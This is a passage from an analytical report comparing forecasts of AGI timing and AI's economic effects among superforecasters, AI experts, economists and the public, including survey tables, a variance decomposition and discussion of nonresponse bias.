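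The table shows the AGI dates people held after months of argument, when the two groups still differed by 14 years on advanced AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes, mainly from forecasts about threats to humanity, that neither group materially changed the other's views.

Hadshar reports how much each group disagreed internally before and after the tournament. On the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of superforecasters' answers fell by 38%, while that of AI experts' answers rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts. The superforecasters therefore converged with each other rather than with the AI experts. The figures for AI experts are much weaker evidence, since one person changing their mind can triple the spread of five answers.

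Participants gave their own explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week and he had forgotten the details of the question by the time it arrived. Another had never seen people change each other's minds in a comment thread and wanted video calls. Someone else wondered whether starting in separate teams had made each side more stubborn. Dropout can't have helped either, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

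The institute's 2023 project with concerned and sceptical participants addressed some of these complaints by being much smaller and including video calls, but the two sides still barely converged on risk. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who worked on both studies, said that participants largely understood each other's arguments by the end. He saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

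Karger also thinks much of that disagreement is about timing. The two groups differed more than a hundredfold on the risk from AI by 2100, but over the next thousand years the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics may have expected AGI later, or they may only have expected slower effects once it exists.

### LEAP in the spring of 2026

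LEAP's eighth wave found no sign that superforecasters expected AGI later than experts did. The superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving, and both groups gave the same 80% probability that it will arrive this century.

The same wave also asked for much nearer-term forecasts about AI's ability to complete software tasks. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete reliably, in hours of work for a human expert. Panelists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. They also forecast the longest tasks that any model would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

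| Median forecast | Longest tasks by end of 2026 | Eight-hour tasks if that pace continued | Eight-hour tasks, as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| US public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the figures in the first and last columns. The middle column is a simple extrapolation that assumes task length keeps doubling at the rate each group expected for the rest of 2026.

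All three groups expected almost the same progress over the next eight months, but their dates for eight-hour tasks are up to nine years apart. After those eight months, superforecasters expected the trend to roughly continue, experts expected it to slow down, and the public expected it to slow down much more. Some members of the public may not have compared their two answers, or may not think in terms of doublings. A survey that asked only about progress through the end of 2026 would have found that the groups nearly agreed.

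### Have superforecasters overtaken the experts?

In 2022, superforecasters expected AGI 14 years later than experts did, and in 2026 they expected it three years earlier than experts. These figures come from two studies that differ in several ways, so the reversal may not reflect a real change in views.

LEAP's dates assume AGI arrives this century, while the XPT's probabilities don't, but this difference explains very little. Applying LEAP's condition to the XPT's AGI figures, again using straight lines, moves the 50% year to about 2066 for superforecasters and 2049 for experts, which still leaves 17 years between them. The exclusion of physical work from LEAP's definition doesn't seem to matter either, since the XPT's criteria for advanced AI didn't require a robot. But LEAP sets a demanding standard for performance in every desk job, whereas the XPT lists tests that a system could pass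 without being able to hold down a job. Superforecasters and experts may well weigh those two kinds of evidence differently.

The XPT and LEAP also surveyed different kinds of experts. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism community has long been interested in AI risk, and its members who work on AI safety tend to give early dates. LEAP did not seek out people who study existential risk. Replacing the XPT's experts with a more ordinary group would make expert dates later, which may explain why the expert median hardly moved between 2022 and 2026 while the superforecasters' median moved 13 years earlier.

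This probably exaggerated the gap in 2022 but didn't create it. AI authors who answered ESPAI that summer gave 2060 for HLMI, the same year that superforecasters gave for advanced AI, even though HLMI is a much harder standard. Hadshar reaches a similar conclusion by putting some of the superforecasters' answers into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could obtain enough computing power to train an AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. This gave a median of about 2080, but the superforecasters never endorsed the model, so the result only loosely indicates what they thought.

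The superforecasters in the XPT and LEAP may not be comparable either. The XPT covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate as well as AI, while LEAP participants answer questions about AI every month for years. A superforecaster who finds AI dull, or thinks it overhyped, has less reason to join LEAP.

The first LEAP waves surveyed the same panel as the eighth. Among forecasts in those waves where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected significantly less progress than experts on 26% and significantly more on 4%. For example, the median superforecaster thought that autonomous vehicles would provide 8% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median expert said 20%. Drugs were the exception, with superforecasters expecting AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in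 2040 and experts expecting 25%.

In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the two groups mostly agreed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Where they differed, experts still tended to expect more progress. Asked when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion, experts said 2032 and superforecasters said 2033.

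Within about five months, superforecasters on the same panel went from giving later dates than experts to giving slightly earlier ones, but the questions were different. Superforecasters may have changed their views quickly in early 2026, or they may always have been more cautious about how fast society would adopt AI than about what AI could do, with only the eighth wave revealing the difference. The forecasts for self-driving cars fit the second explanation. So do the eighth wave's results, in which superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts but still expected AI to have a slightly smaller impact by 2040. The XPT is evidence against that explanation, because in 2022 superforecasters were also more cautious than experts about AI benchmark scores, which have nothing to do with adoption.

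The institute could settle much of this by asking LEAP's panel the XPT's question about advanced AI in its original wording. Until it does, the evidence supports only the claim that superforecasters no longer expect AGI noticeably later than a broad group of experts, not that they now expect it sooner.

### Forecasters who follow AI closely

Good forecasters also disagreed with each other about AGI timelines in the winter of 2022–23, so there was no single "superforecasters' view". Samotsvety is a forecasting team with a strong record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Its members met to update their AGI forecasts on January 21, 2023, less than three months after the XPT closed. The eight who gave numbers assigned AGI an average probability of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023).

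The XPT's superforecasters had said 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%. The two groups gave similar odds of AGI by the end of the century but very different odds for the next few years. The most sceptical Samotsvety forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance by 2030, twenty times the XPT median.

Definitions account for some of this. Samotsvety's AGI is a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. The forecasters agreed to interpret this in spirit, to avoid arguments over odd cases. It's closer to the XPT's advanced AI, which also includes a Turing test, than to Bostrom's verdict. On that comparison the gap is still about twenty years, with a median of 2060 for the XPT and an average 50% year of 2041 for Samotsvety. (The average is somewhat late because of two members who gave 2050 and 2060. The other six all fell between 2034 and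 2039.)

ChatGPT also came out between the two sets of forecasts, and Samotsvety's members mention spending time with the latest systems as one reason for their update. Their previous forecast, in 2022, gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. A straight line between their new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% by the same date, a substantial increase, though they describe the old forecast as only "a bit lower". Still, the two groups already disagreed before ChatGPT, since even Samotsvety's old figure was more than double the XPT superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2042, which works out at roughly 13%.

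Interest in AI probably matters more. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least read a long report on the risk from power-seeking AI and discussed it section by section over several weeks. The team warns that members who consider AI important may have been more likely to join the exercise. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about the whole team, and says that the XPT's superforecasters lacked expertise in AI. Some XPT teams gave as one reason for earlier dates that people who spend a lot of time thinking about AI timelines tend to have shorter ones.

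As with safety researchers, it is unclear whether studying AI leads forecasters to expect AGI sooner or whether expecting it sooner leads them to study AI. The team's dates deserve more weight only if its members learned something from studying AI that the other forecasters missed. Samotsvety's members had a similar worry and discussed how far to distrust the arguments they happened to have come across.

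Samotsvety isn't fully independent of the AI safety field, either. Eli Lifland, one of its leading members, also works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, so early dates from both groups are weaker evidence than early dates from two unconnected groups.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds no empirical basis for trusting superforecasters over AI researchers on AGI, or the reverse, since AI researchers mostly lack a forecasting record and superforecasters mostly lack knowledge of the field. The XPT hasn't provided one so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the short-run XPT questions that have resolved, though both groups underestimated progress in AI.

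### The public

LEAP's public panel expects less AI progress than its experts do. In the first three waves, the public's median implied less progress than the experts' on 71% of forecasts, more on 21%, and did not differ significantly on the rest. In the eighth wave, the public expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts did.

Typical members of the two groups differ less than those percentages suggest. The institute calculates that a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, 16% more often than the 50% expected by chance. The public also doesn't always predict the slowest progress. It expected more self-driving rideshare trips by the end of 2030 than the superforecasters did (12% against 8%), and it gave the earliest date of any group, 2031, for those three tiny companies worth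 $10 billion each.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) found that non-experts expected HLMI much earlier than experts did. The survey, run in early 2017, covered 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2039 among the readers, 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists. The readers also gave dates seven to nine years earlier for a 10% chance, and thought more jobs were at risk from automation in the next two decades than the experts did.

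Walsh's experts gave dates close to those in the 2016 ESPAI, but Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet than ESPAI's. The similar dates are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they would be if the definitions matched. The difference in definitions doesn't affect the comparison within Walsh's survey, where everyone answered the same question.

These readers were not typical of the public, however. They were young and well educated, with 85% holding a degree. They found the survey through an article about an AI beating some of the world's best poker players, which also discussed how many jobs machines might take and ended by inviting readers to take part. They then had to classify up to 70 occupations before they reached the question about HLMI. LEAP's public panelists weren't recruited through a story about an AI's success, and the institute weights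 their answers to match the US population.

Experts have also moved their dates earlier since 2017, which would narrow the gap Walsh found but probably not reverse it. If his readers still said 2039, their date would be earlier than the 2047 that AI authors gave for HLMI in 2023 and the 2050 that LEAP's experts gave for AGI in 2026, though both of those definitions are stricter than his. How he recruited his readers is the likelier reason they look so different from LEAP's public. People who click on AI news and then volunteer for a survey about it may have more in common with Samotsvety than with the general public.

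## Do economists expect AI to transform the economy later than AI specialists do?

Economists don't seem to expect capable AI later than AI specialists do, but they expect it to raise economic growth by less. The best evidence is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in which Karger and colleagues asked both groups about the same scenarios. They asked how large the effects would be at two points in time, not when AI would transform the economy, so it is hard to tell from the results whether economists expect that transformation later.

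The claim "AI will transform the economy by 2040" combines a forecast of when AI will be capable of most work with a forecast of how that would affect growth, employment and inequality. An economist might reject the claim because she doesn't expect such AI until 2060, or because she expects it in 2030 but thinks companies will need decades to make use of it. Her answer to a question about growth alone wouldn't show which reason she has.

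### Who took part, and what they were told to imagine

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and was about the US economy. After removing people who didn't fit their criteria, Karger and colleagues had four groups:

- 69 economists, found through publications on AI, growth and technological change, conferences, top-100 departments and lists of well-known economists
- 52 "AI experts", of whom 27 were research and engineering staff at companies that build or apply frontier models and 25 were AI policy researchers at US think tanks and similar institutes
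- 38 superforecasters
- 401 members of the US public, recruited through an online survey platform

The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished. The economists who finished were more likely to be European and were more junior than those invited, so the paper weights their answers by continent and experience. Only two came from the list of well-known economists. Almost half of the AI experts work on policy, so this group does not represent the people who build AI.

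Everyone read descriptions of three worlds at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
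- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it, and robots can do the housework in any home in the world.

AI counts as having a capability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. As in ESPAI, respondents were to ignore whether anyone had adopted the technology. They then gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel looking back from the end of 2030.

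| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| US public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Economists and AI experts differ by two percentage points in the probability they assign to rapid AI progress, and by half a point for slow progress. Estimates vary far more within each group. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

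The groups may look closer than they are because the survey showed everyone the average forecast of LEAP's experts from mid-2025 (30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid progress), and people who are unsure tend to stay near a number they have just read. But forecasts were also similar across groups in LEAP's own panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median probability of rapid progress was 20% among its 54 economists, 23% among its 126 AI industry and policy experts, and 15% among its 51 computer scientists. LEAP also found few differences between its expert categories in 2025.

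These figures are not probabilities of AGI by 2030, because respondents had to pick the closest of three scenarios. The rapid scenario could be the closest even if some of the capabilities it describes, such as AI novelists and plumbers, did not exist. The figures also give little information about the 2030s, and no survey has published AGI dates for economists separately.

### What each group expects to happen

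For each outcome, respondents gave an unconditional forecast, which reflected everything they believed, including their doubts about AI, and then a forecast for each scenario. In the table, the number before the arrow is the unconditional median and the number after it is the median for the rapid-progress scenario.

| | Recent value | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | US public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
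| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.4% | 2.5 → 3.3 | 2.5 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 3.7 | 2.4 → 3.5 |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | | 2.5 → 3.5 | 3.0 → 5.3 | 2.5 → 4.0 | 2.8 → 4.5 |
| Productivity growth a year, 2025–29 | 1.0% | 1.2 → 2.0 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 2.0 |
| Productivity growth a year, 2045–49 | | 1.5 → 2.5 | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 2.2 | 1.3 → 2.5 |
| Labor-force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0 → 59.3 | 61.1 → 60.0 | 62.0 → 59.0 | 62.0 → 60.6 |
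| Labor-force participation, 2050 | | 58.3 → 55.0 | 60.0 → 54.0 | 58.2 → 54.6 | 60.0 → 57.7 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2030 | 71.2% | 73.2 → 75.0 | 72.9 → 75.0 | 72.1 → 74.4 | 72.0 → 75.0 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2050 | | 75.0 → 80.0 | 75.0 → 80.0 | 74.5 → 75.0 | 75.0 → 80.0 |

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Labor-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over, outside the armed forces and institutions, who are working or looking for work.

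The four groups' actual expectations for 2030 are nearly the same. The economists are not pessimistic by the standards of their profession. Their 2.5% forecast for the late 2020s is higher than eight of nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and other bodies, most of which are close to 2%. Their forecast for the late 2040s is well above the two available comparisons, 1.3% and 1.6%.

If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect large changes, but ones with precedents. The US last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939, according to Karger and colleagues. No group's median growth forecast comes close to the 20% or 30% a year that some models produce.

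The paper attributes about 10 million "lost jobs" to AI in this scenario, in which economists expect labour force participation to fall 7 points, from 62% to 55%. They expect a fall of 2.8 points even if AI progress is slow, mostly because the population is ageing, which leaves 4.2 points for AI. That is about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which the paper rounds down. The figure counts only people who would have stopped both working and looking for work, so it leaves out the unemployed.

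Summaries of such results can easily obscure the condition they depend on. Semafor first reported that US economists predict substantial gains and significant job losses as AI takes off, and only then mentioned that this applied to the fastest scenarios. The average economist gives the fastest scenario a 14% chance.

The medians also don't show how unsure the economists are. Assuming rapid AI progress, their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7% a year. In the same scenario, the paper's pooled forecast gives about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

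### The gap between economists and AI experts

Economists and AI experts differ most on annual growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. The economists' median forecast is 3.5%, which would double the economy in 20 years, and the AI experts' is 5.3%, which would double it in a little over 13. The groups do disagree about how AI affects an economy, but the gap is less certain than the medians suggest. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (3.0% to 4.0% for economists and 3.5% to 7.0% for AI experts), and the economists' unweighted median is 4.0%.

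On the same question, the economists in LEAP's February panel had a median of 4.0%, the industry and policy experts 6.0% and the computer scientists 5.5%. The gap is about two points in both samples, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Much of the gap between AI experts and economists comes from a minority of AI experts with very high forecasts. In the original survey, a quarter of AI experts expected growth of about 3% or less, much like the more cautious economists, while another quarter expected 10% or more. For the late 2020s, 36% of AI experts and 23% of economists expected growth of at least 5% if AI progressed rapidly.

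AI experts are also more pessimistic about workers than economists are. If progress is rapid, they expect 8% unemployment in 2050 and a 40% labor share of national income, while economists expect 6% and 45%. They expect the median household to earn $95,000 a year in today's terms, compared with the economists' $100,000, even though they forecast a much larger economy. Economists who expect at least 5% growth under rapid progress share some of this pessimism, and put labor force participation in 2050 at about 47%, compared with 58% among other economists.

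A simple exchange shows how little of the growth gap comes from views about capability. For the late 2020s, the median economist expects growth of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Weighting these by the economists' probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.47%.

With the AI experts' probabilities instead, the answer is 2.49%. But if the economists keep their own probabilities and borrow the AI experts' growth forecasts (2.3%, 3.0% and 3.7%), it rises to 2.83%. So the difference in consequences matters much more than the difference in capability, and even that is worth only about a third of a point a year. It doesn't appear at all in the two groups' direct answers, which are both 2.5%. (The calculation treats medians from separate questions as one person's beliefs, so small discrepancies like this are to be expected.)

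The same exchange for the late 2040s gives a difference of about one point from consequences and still almost nothing from capability. That result is harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One economist expected all three scenarios to converge by 2050, with AI at the rapid level in every case. Another doubted that language models could ever reach that level without fundamentally new methods. The survey records this disagreement about capability after 2030 as different growth forecasts within a scenario. Some of the gap between economists and AI experts in 2050 could also come from disagreement about later capability.

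### How the paper splits the disagreement

Karger and colleagues also ask why forecasts differ *among* economists, in response to a debate about published growth estimates. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 of these estimates, ranging from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. Karger and colleagues report that Cunningham concluded the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics", but they find that it is about the economics.

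Their method divides up variance, the usual measure of spread, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Let Y be the outcome, such as GDP growth. Let R record whether progress is rapid, and let I be a forecaster picked at random. E stands for an average and Var for a variance, and a vertical bar means "given". Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I]).

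In order, the four terms measure:

1. how unsure each forecaster is about growth within a scenario
2. how much forecasters disagree about growth within a scenario
3. how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen
4. how much forecasters disagree about which scenario will happen

Only terms 2 and 4 are disagreement. Term 2 is meant to capture disagreement about economic effects and term 4 disagreement about capability.

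To calculate the formula's four terms, the researchers fit a curve to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, once for their overall view and once assuming rapid progress. The overall curve should be a mixture of the rapid-progress curve and a curve for the slow and moderate scenarios combined, weighted by that person's probability of rapid progress. The researchers can therefore work out the combined curve from the other two. They drop people whose answers can't be reconciled, then pool the remaining curves to calculate the terms.

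Two imaginary pairs of economists illustrate what affects each term. In both pairs, each economist's forecast within a scenario has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so term 1 is 1.2² = 1.44.

| | Pair who disagree about capability | Pair who disagree about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 5% and 25% | 15% and 15% |
| Growth if progress is not rapid | 2.5% and 2.5% | 2% and 3% |
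| Growth if progress is rapid | 3.5% and 3.5% | 3% and 4% |
| Term 1: own uncertainty about growth | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Term 2: disagreement about effects | 0 | 0.25 |
| Term 3: own uncertainty about the scenario | 0.1175 | 0.1275 |
| Term 4: disagreement about capability | 0.01 | 0 |

In the first pair, one person thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as the other does, but each probability is just 0.1 away from the average of 0.15. Rapid progress adds one point of growth, so their overall growth forecasts are only 0.1 points from the average, and 0.1² is 0.01. In the second pair, each person's growth forecast is half a point from the pair's average in either scenario, and 0.5² is 0.25.

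The real results look much like this, for AI experts as well as economists:

| Share of variance | Economists, GDP growth 2025–29 | AI experts, GDP growth 2025–29 | Economists, participation 2050 | AI experts, participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 79.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 14.3% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
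| Disagreement about capability | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

In forecasts of growth in the late 2020s, economists' disagreement about AI's effects is about fifty times as large as their disagreement about its capability. Both disagreements are small compared with each economist's own uncertainty, so the forecast ranges of two randomly chosen economists would mostly overlap, even if their central forecasts differed.

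Economists' probabilities for rapid progress vary a good deal despite the 0.3%, with the middle half running from about 7% to 20%. The term is tiny because they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. If the first imaginary pair thought it would add ten points instead of one, term 4 would be a hundred times larger, at 1.0, and would easily exceed the second pair's 0.25. So the result holds for people who expect modest effects, but whether capable AI arrives would matter far more among people who expect it to cause explosive growth.

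This partly reconciles the paper with Cunningham. The lowest and highest published estimates are based on very different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. In the models Cunningham lists, Daron Acemoglu gets the extra 0.07 points a year by assuming that AI affects 4.6% of all tasks within ten years, while Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year by assuming that machines can do every task within twenty years. Part of the difference is economic, though. Acemoglu gets 4.6% by multiplying the 20% of tasks exposed to AI by the 23% of those that companies could profitably automate within a decade, and the 23% depends partly on economics as well as on what AI can do.

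A model's results can also differ from what its authors believe. The model from the research organisation Epoch AI produces the extra 30 points, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may have missed the people with the most extreme views of AI progress.

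The terms also don't match the two questions exactly. Because the paper combines slow and moderate progress, disagreement about which of those is likelier counts toward term 2, as if it were about effects. Economists were more divided on this than on any other capability question. Judging from the spread of their probabilities and the 0.6-point difference in growth between the two scenarios, this disagreement probably accounts for 1% or 2% of the total variance in growth for the late 2020s. If it were counted under capability instead, disagreement about effects would still be at least five times as large as disagreement about capability.

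Karger and colleagues also note that two people can picture different things when they read the same scenario, for instance because one assumes better robots. They think this matters little, since most respondents who departed from the text did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The problem is more serious for 2050, because respondents also had to imagine another twenty years of AI progress that the scenarios don't describe. The table's figures for participation in 2050 are therefore weaker evidence about economics than those for growth in the late 2020s.

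A simpler but cruder comparison splits economists by how likely they thought rapid AI progress was. Those who gave it an above-median probability expected overall growth of 2.6% in the late 2020s, and the others expected 2.2%, with a lot of overlap between the groups. Assuming rapid progress, the first group forecast 3.3% and the second 3.5%. So how fast an economist expects AI to improve is a rather weak predictor of the growth they forecast.

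### Why capable AI might change the economy slowly

Economists' most common reason was that technologies take a long time to spread. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, whose effects took decades to show clearly in productivity figures. One wrote that the median manufacturing company took fifty years to switch to electricity. This economist expected companies to adopt AI faster, but thought they would still have to reorganise and deal with regulation first.

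Other economists stressed bottlenecks. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of their comments, power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build, and AI's gains would be smaller in industries that still depend on human labor. An ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could also offset some of the benefit. Several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

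The respondents with the highest growth forecasts replied that AI would speed up science itself. They expected breakthroughs, some before 2030, large enough to outweigh the demographic and political drag on growth. More cautious economists accepted part of this argument, agreeing that AI could add most to growth through research. One economist with a mid-range forecast argued that AI should spread faster than electricity did because most companies can rent it through the cloud without rebuilding their factories.

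The delay between advances in AI and their economic effects is a good reason to expect low growth by 2030. It is a weaker reason to expect only 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, as the economists forecast, because that forecast assumes AI surpassed people at most tasks nearly twenty years earlier. The forecast is defensible only if adoption takes as long as it did for electricity, some bottleneck never goes away, or the boom is over by then. At least one economist gave the last explanation, writing that the economy would have absorbed most of AI's one-off boost by 2050.

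The survey can't show whether economists expect a later transformation, because it asks about growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 but not in the fifteen years between. Someone who expects growth to reach 8% in the late 2030s and return to 3% by 2045 would look like a sceptic in both periods. The forecasts of labor force participation help a little, because most people who left work in the 2030s would still be out of the labor force in 2050. The median economist expects 55% of adults to be in the labor force then, even if AI progress is rapid, so it's unlikely that many economists expect a transformation that ends most human work.

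Some of the economists' arguments are about how growth is measured rather than how fast AI will change the economy. One economist pointed out that much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no payment and so adds nothing to GDP, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could reduce the measured output of health care. Some of the people who forecast the highest growth thought US GDP might stop being meaningful if the world changed radically. Both points suggest that low growth forecasts are an imperfect guide to how much change someone expects.

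### Other surveys of economists

Most other polls of economists don't separate capability from its effects. Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, a poll of prominent American and European economists, asked whether they agreed that, within ten years, adopting AI would bring Americans and Western Europeans "a substantial increase" in how fast their real incomes per person grow. Weighting each answer by the economist's confidence, the Clark Center reports:

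| | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US panel | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| European panel | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

Few of them rejected the idea, but about half were uncertain. The statement doesn't define "substantial", so the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, who expect growth about half a percentage point above most official forecasts, could reasonably agree or disagree that this qualifies. The poll also doesn't show what the uncertain half were uncertain about. Acemoglu's comment on it gives two possible reasons: the applications that would raise productivity don't exist yet, and complex organisations will take time to adopt them when they do.

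The World Economic Forum (2026) asked chief economists more directly about timing. They expected meaningful productivity gains from AI in the largest economies within a year or two, and job losses spread over the coming decade. That is sooner than talk of decades-long delays suggests, though gains that chief economists consider meaningful could still change national growth by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. The survey had no matching group of AI specialists, so it can't show which group expects the effects first.

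## Could the gaps come from who chooses to answer?

Some of the gaps could come from who chooses to answer. Surveys that recruit in different ways reach different people, and this alone could produce large gaps between their results. Differences in who answers are less likely to explain a gap between groups within one survey, such as the regional gap in ESPAI, though no check has ruled this out.

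A survey sample can become unrepresentative in two ways. The first is selection, because organisers decide whom to invite. ESPAI, for example, can't include an engineer who never publishes. The second is nonresponse bias, which occurs if the invitees who answer hold different opinions from those who don't.

The size of the nonresponse error follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a fraction r of invitees answer and give an average forecast of R, while the rest would have given an average of N. The true average is rR + (1 − r)N, so a survey that reports R is wrong by

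R − [rR + (1 − r)N] = (1 − r)(R − N).

If 15% of the people invited to a survey answer, the error is 85% of the difference between those who answer and those who don't, so a ten-year difference produces an error of 8.5 years. If the two groups think alike, the error is zero, however few people answer.

Who chooses to answer can skew each group's estimate, but the gap between two groups is wrong only by the difference between their errors. If enthusiasts are overrepresented to the same degree among economists and computer scientists, both groups' dates come out too early by about the same amount, and the gap stays about the same. Unequal response rates alone have little effect. If 15% of one group and 25% of the other answer, and respondents give dates ten years earlier than nonrespondents would in both groups, the gap is off by only one year. The greater risk is that different kinds of people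 answer in each group.

### The worst case

If 15% of invitees answer a survey and 40% of those expect HLMI before 2040, then 6 of every 100 invitees are known to expect it by then, and the views of 85 are unknown. The true share among all invitees could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those 85 expect it, to 91%, if all of them do.

These limits are 85 percentage points apart because 85% of the people invited did not answer. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow the gap if the response rate stayed the same. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the people who did not answer. One option is to assume a limit on how much more likely one group is to answer than another. If people who expect HLMI before 2040 are k times as likely to answer as everyone else, and they make up a share s of the answers, then their share of everyone invited is s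 ÷ [s + k(1 − s)].

| Assumption | True share expecting HLMI before 2040 |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 91% |
| Neither side is more than twice as likely to answer | 25% to 57% |
| Neither side is more than 1.6 times as likely to answer | 29% to 52% |
| Both sides are equally likely to answer | 40% |

The 1.6 figure comes from the largest imbalance Grace and colleagues found in the 2023 ESPAI. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and 1 ÷ 0.61 is about 1.6. People's opinions could affect whether they take part more than their employers do, so 1.6 is a reasonable guess rather than a true limit.

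If only 25% of respondents in a second group expect HLMI before 2040, the measured gap between the two groups is 15 points. The true gap is 12 points if people who expect HLMI that early are 1.6 times as likely as others to answer in both groups, and 17 points if others are 1.6 times as likely to answer in both. If the bias runs in opposite directions in the two groups, the true gap could be 34 points, or the second group could be 5 points ahead.

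### Who answered the surveys of AI authors

| Survey | People contacted | Answered | Response rate | How respondents differed from non-respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | Fewer citations, less senior, fewer women |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Lower h-index (a measure of citations and output), more academics |
| ESPAI 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | – |
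| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | Fewer in industry, fewer women, fewer highly cited |

These response rates are typical. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Most of the field still didn't respond, so it matters what kind of person did.

AI Impacts tried to attract people who had no special interest in the subject. Its invitations hid the topic, and before the main 2023 survey it offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another group of about the same size. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The payments may have worked less well in some countries, where people could only direct the money to charity. If those countries are concentrated in one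 region, respondents there may have been more interested in the topic than respondents elsewhere.

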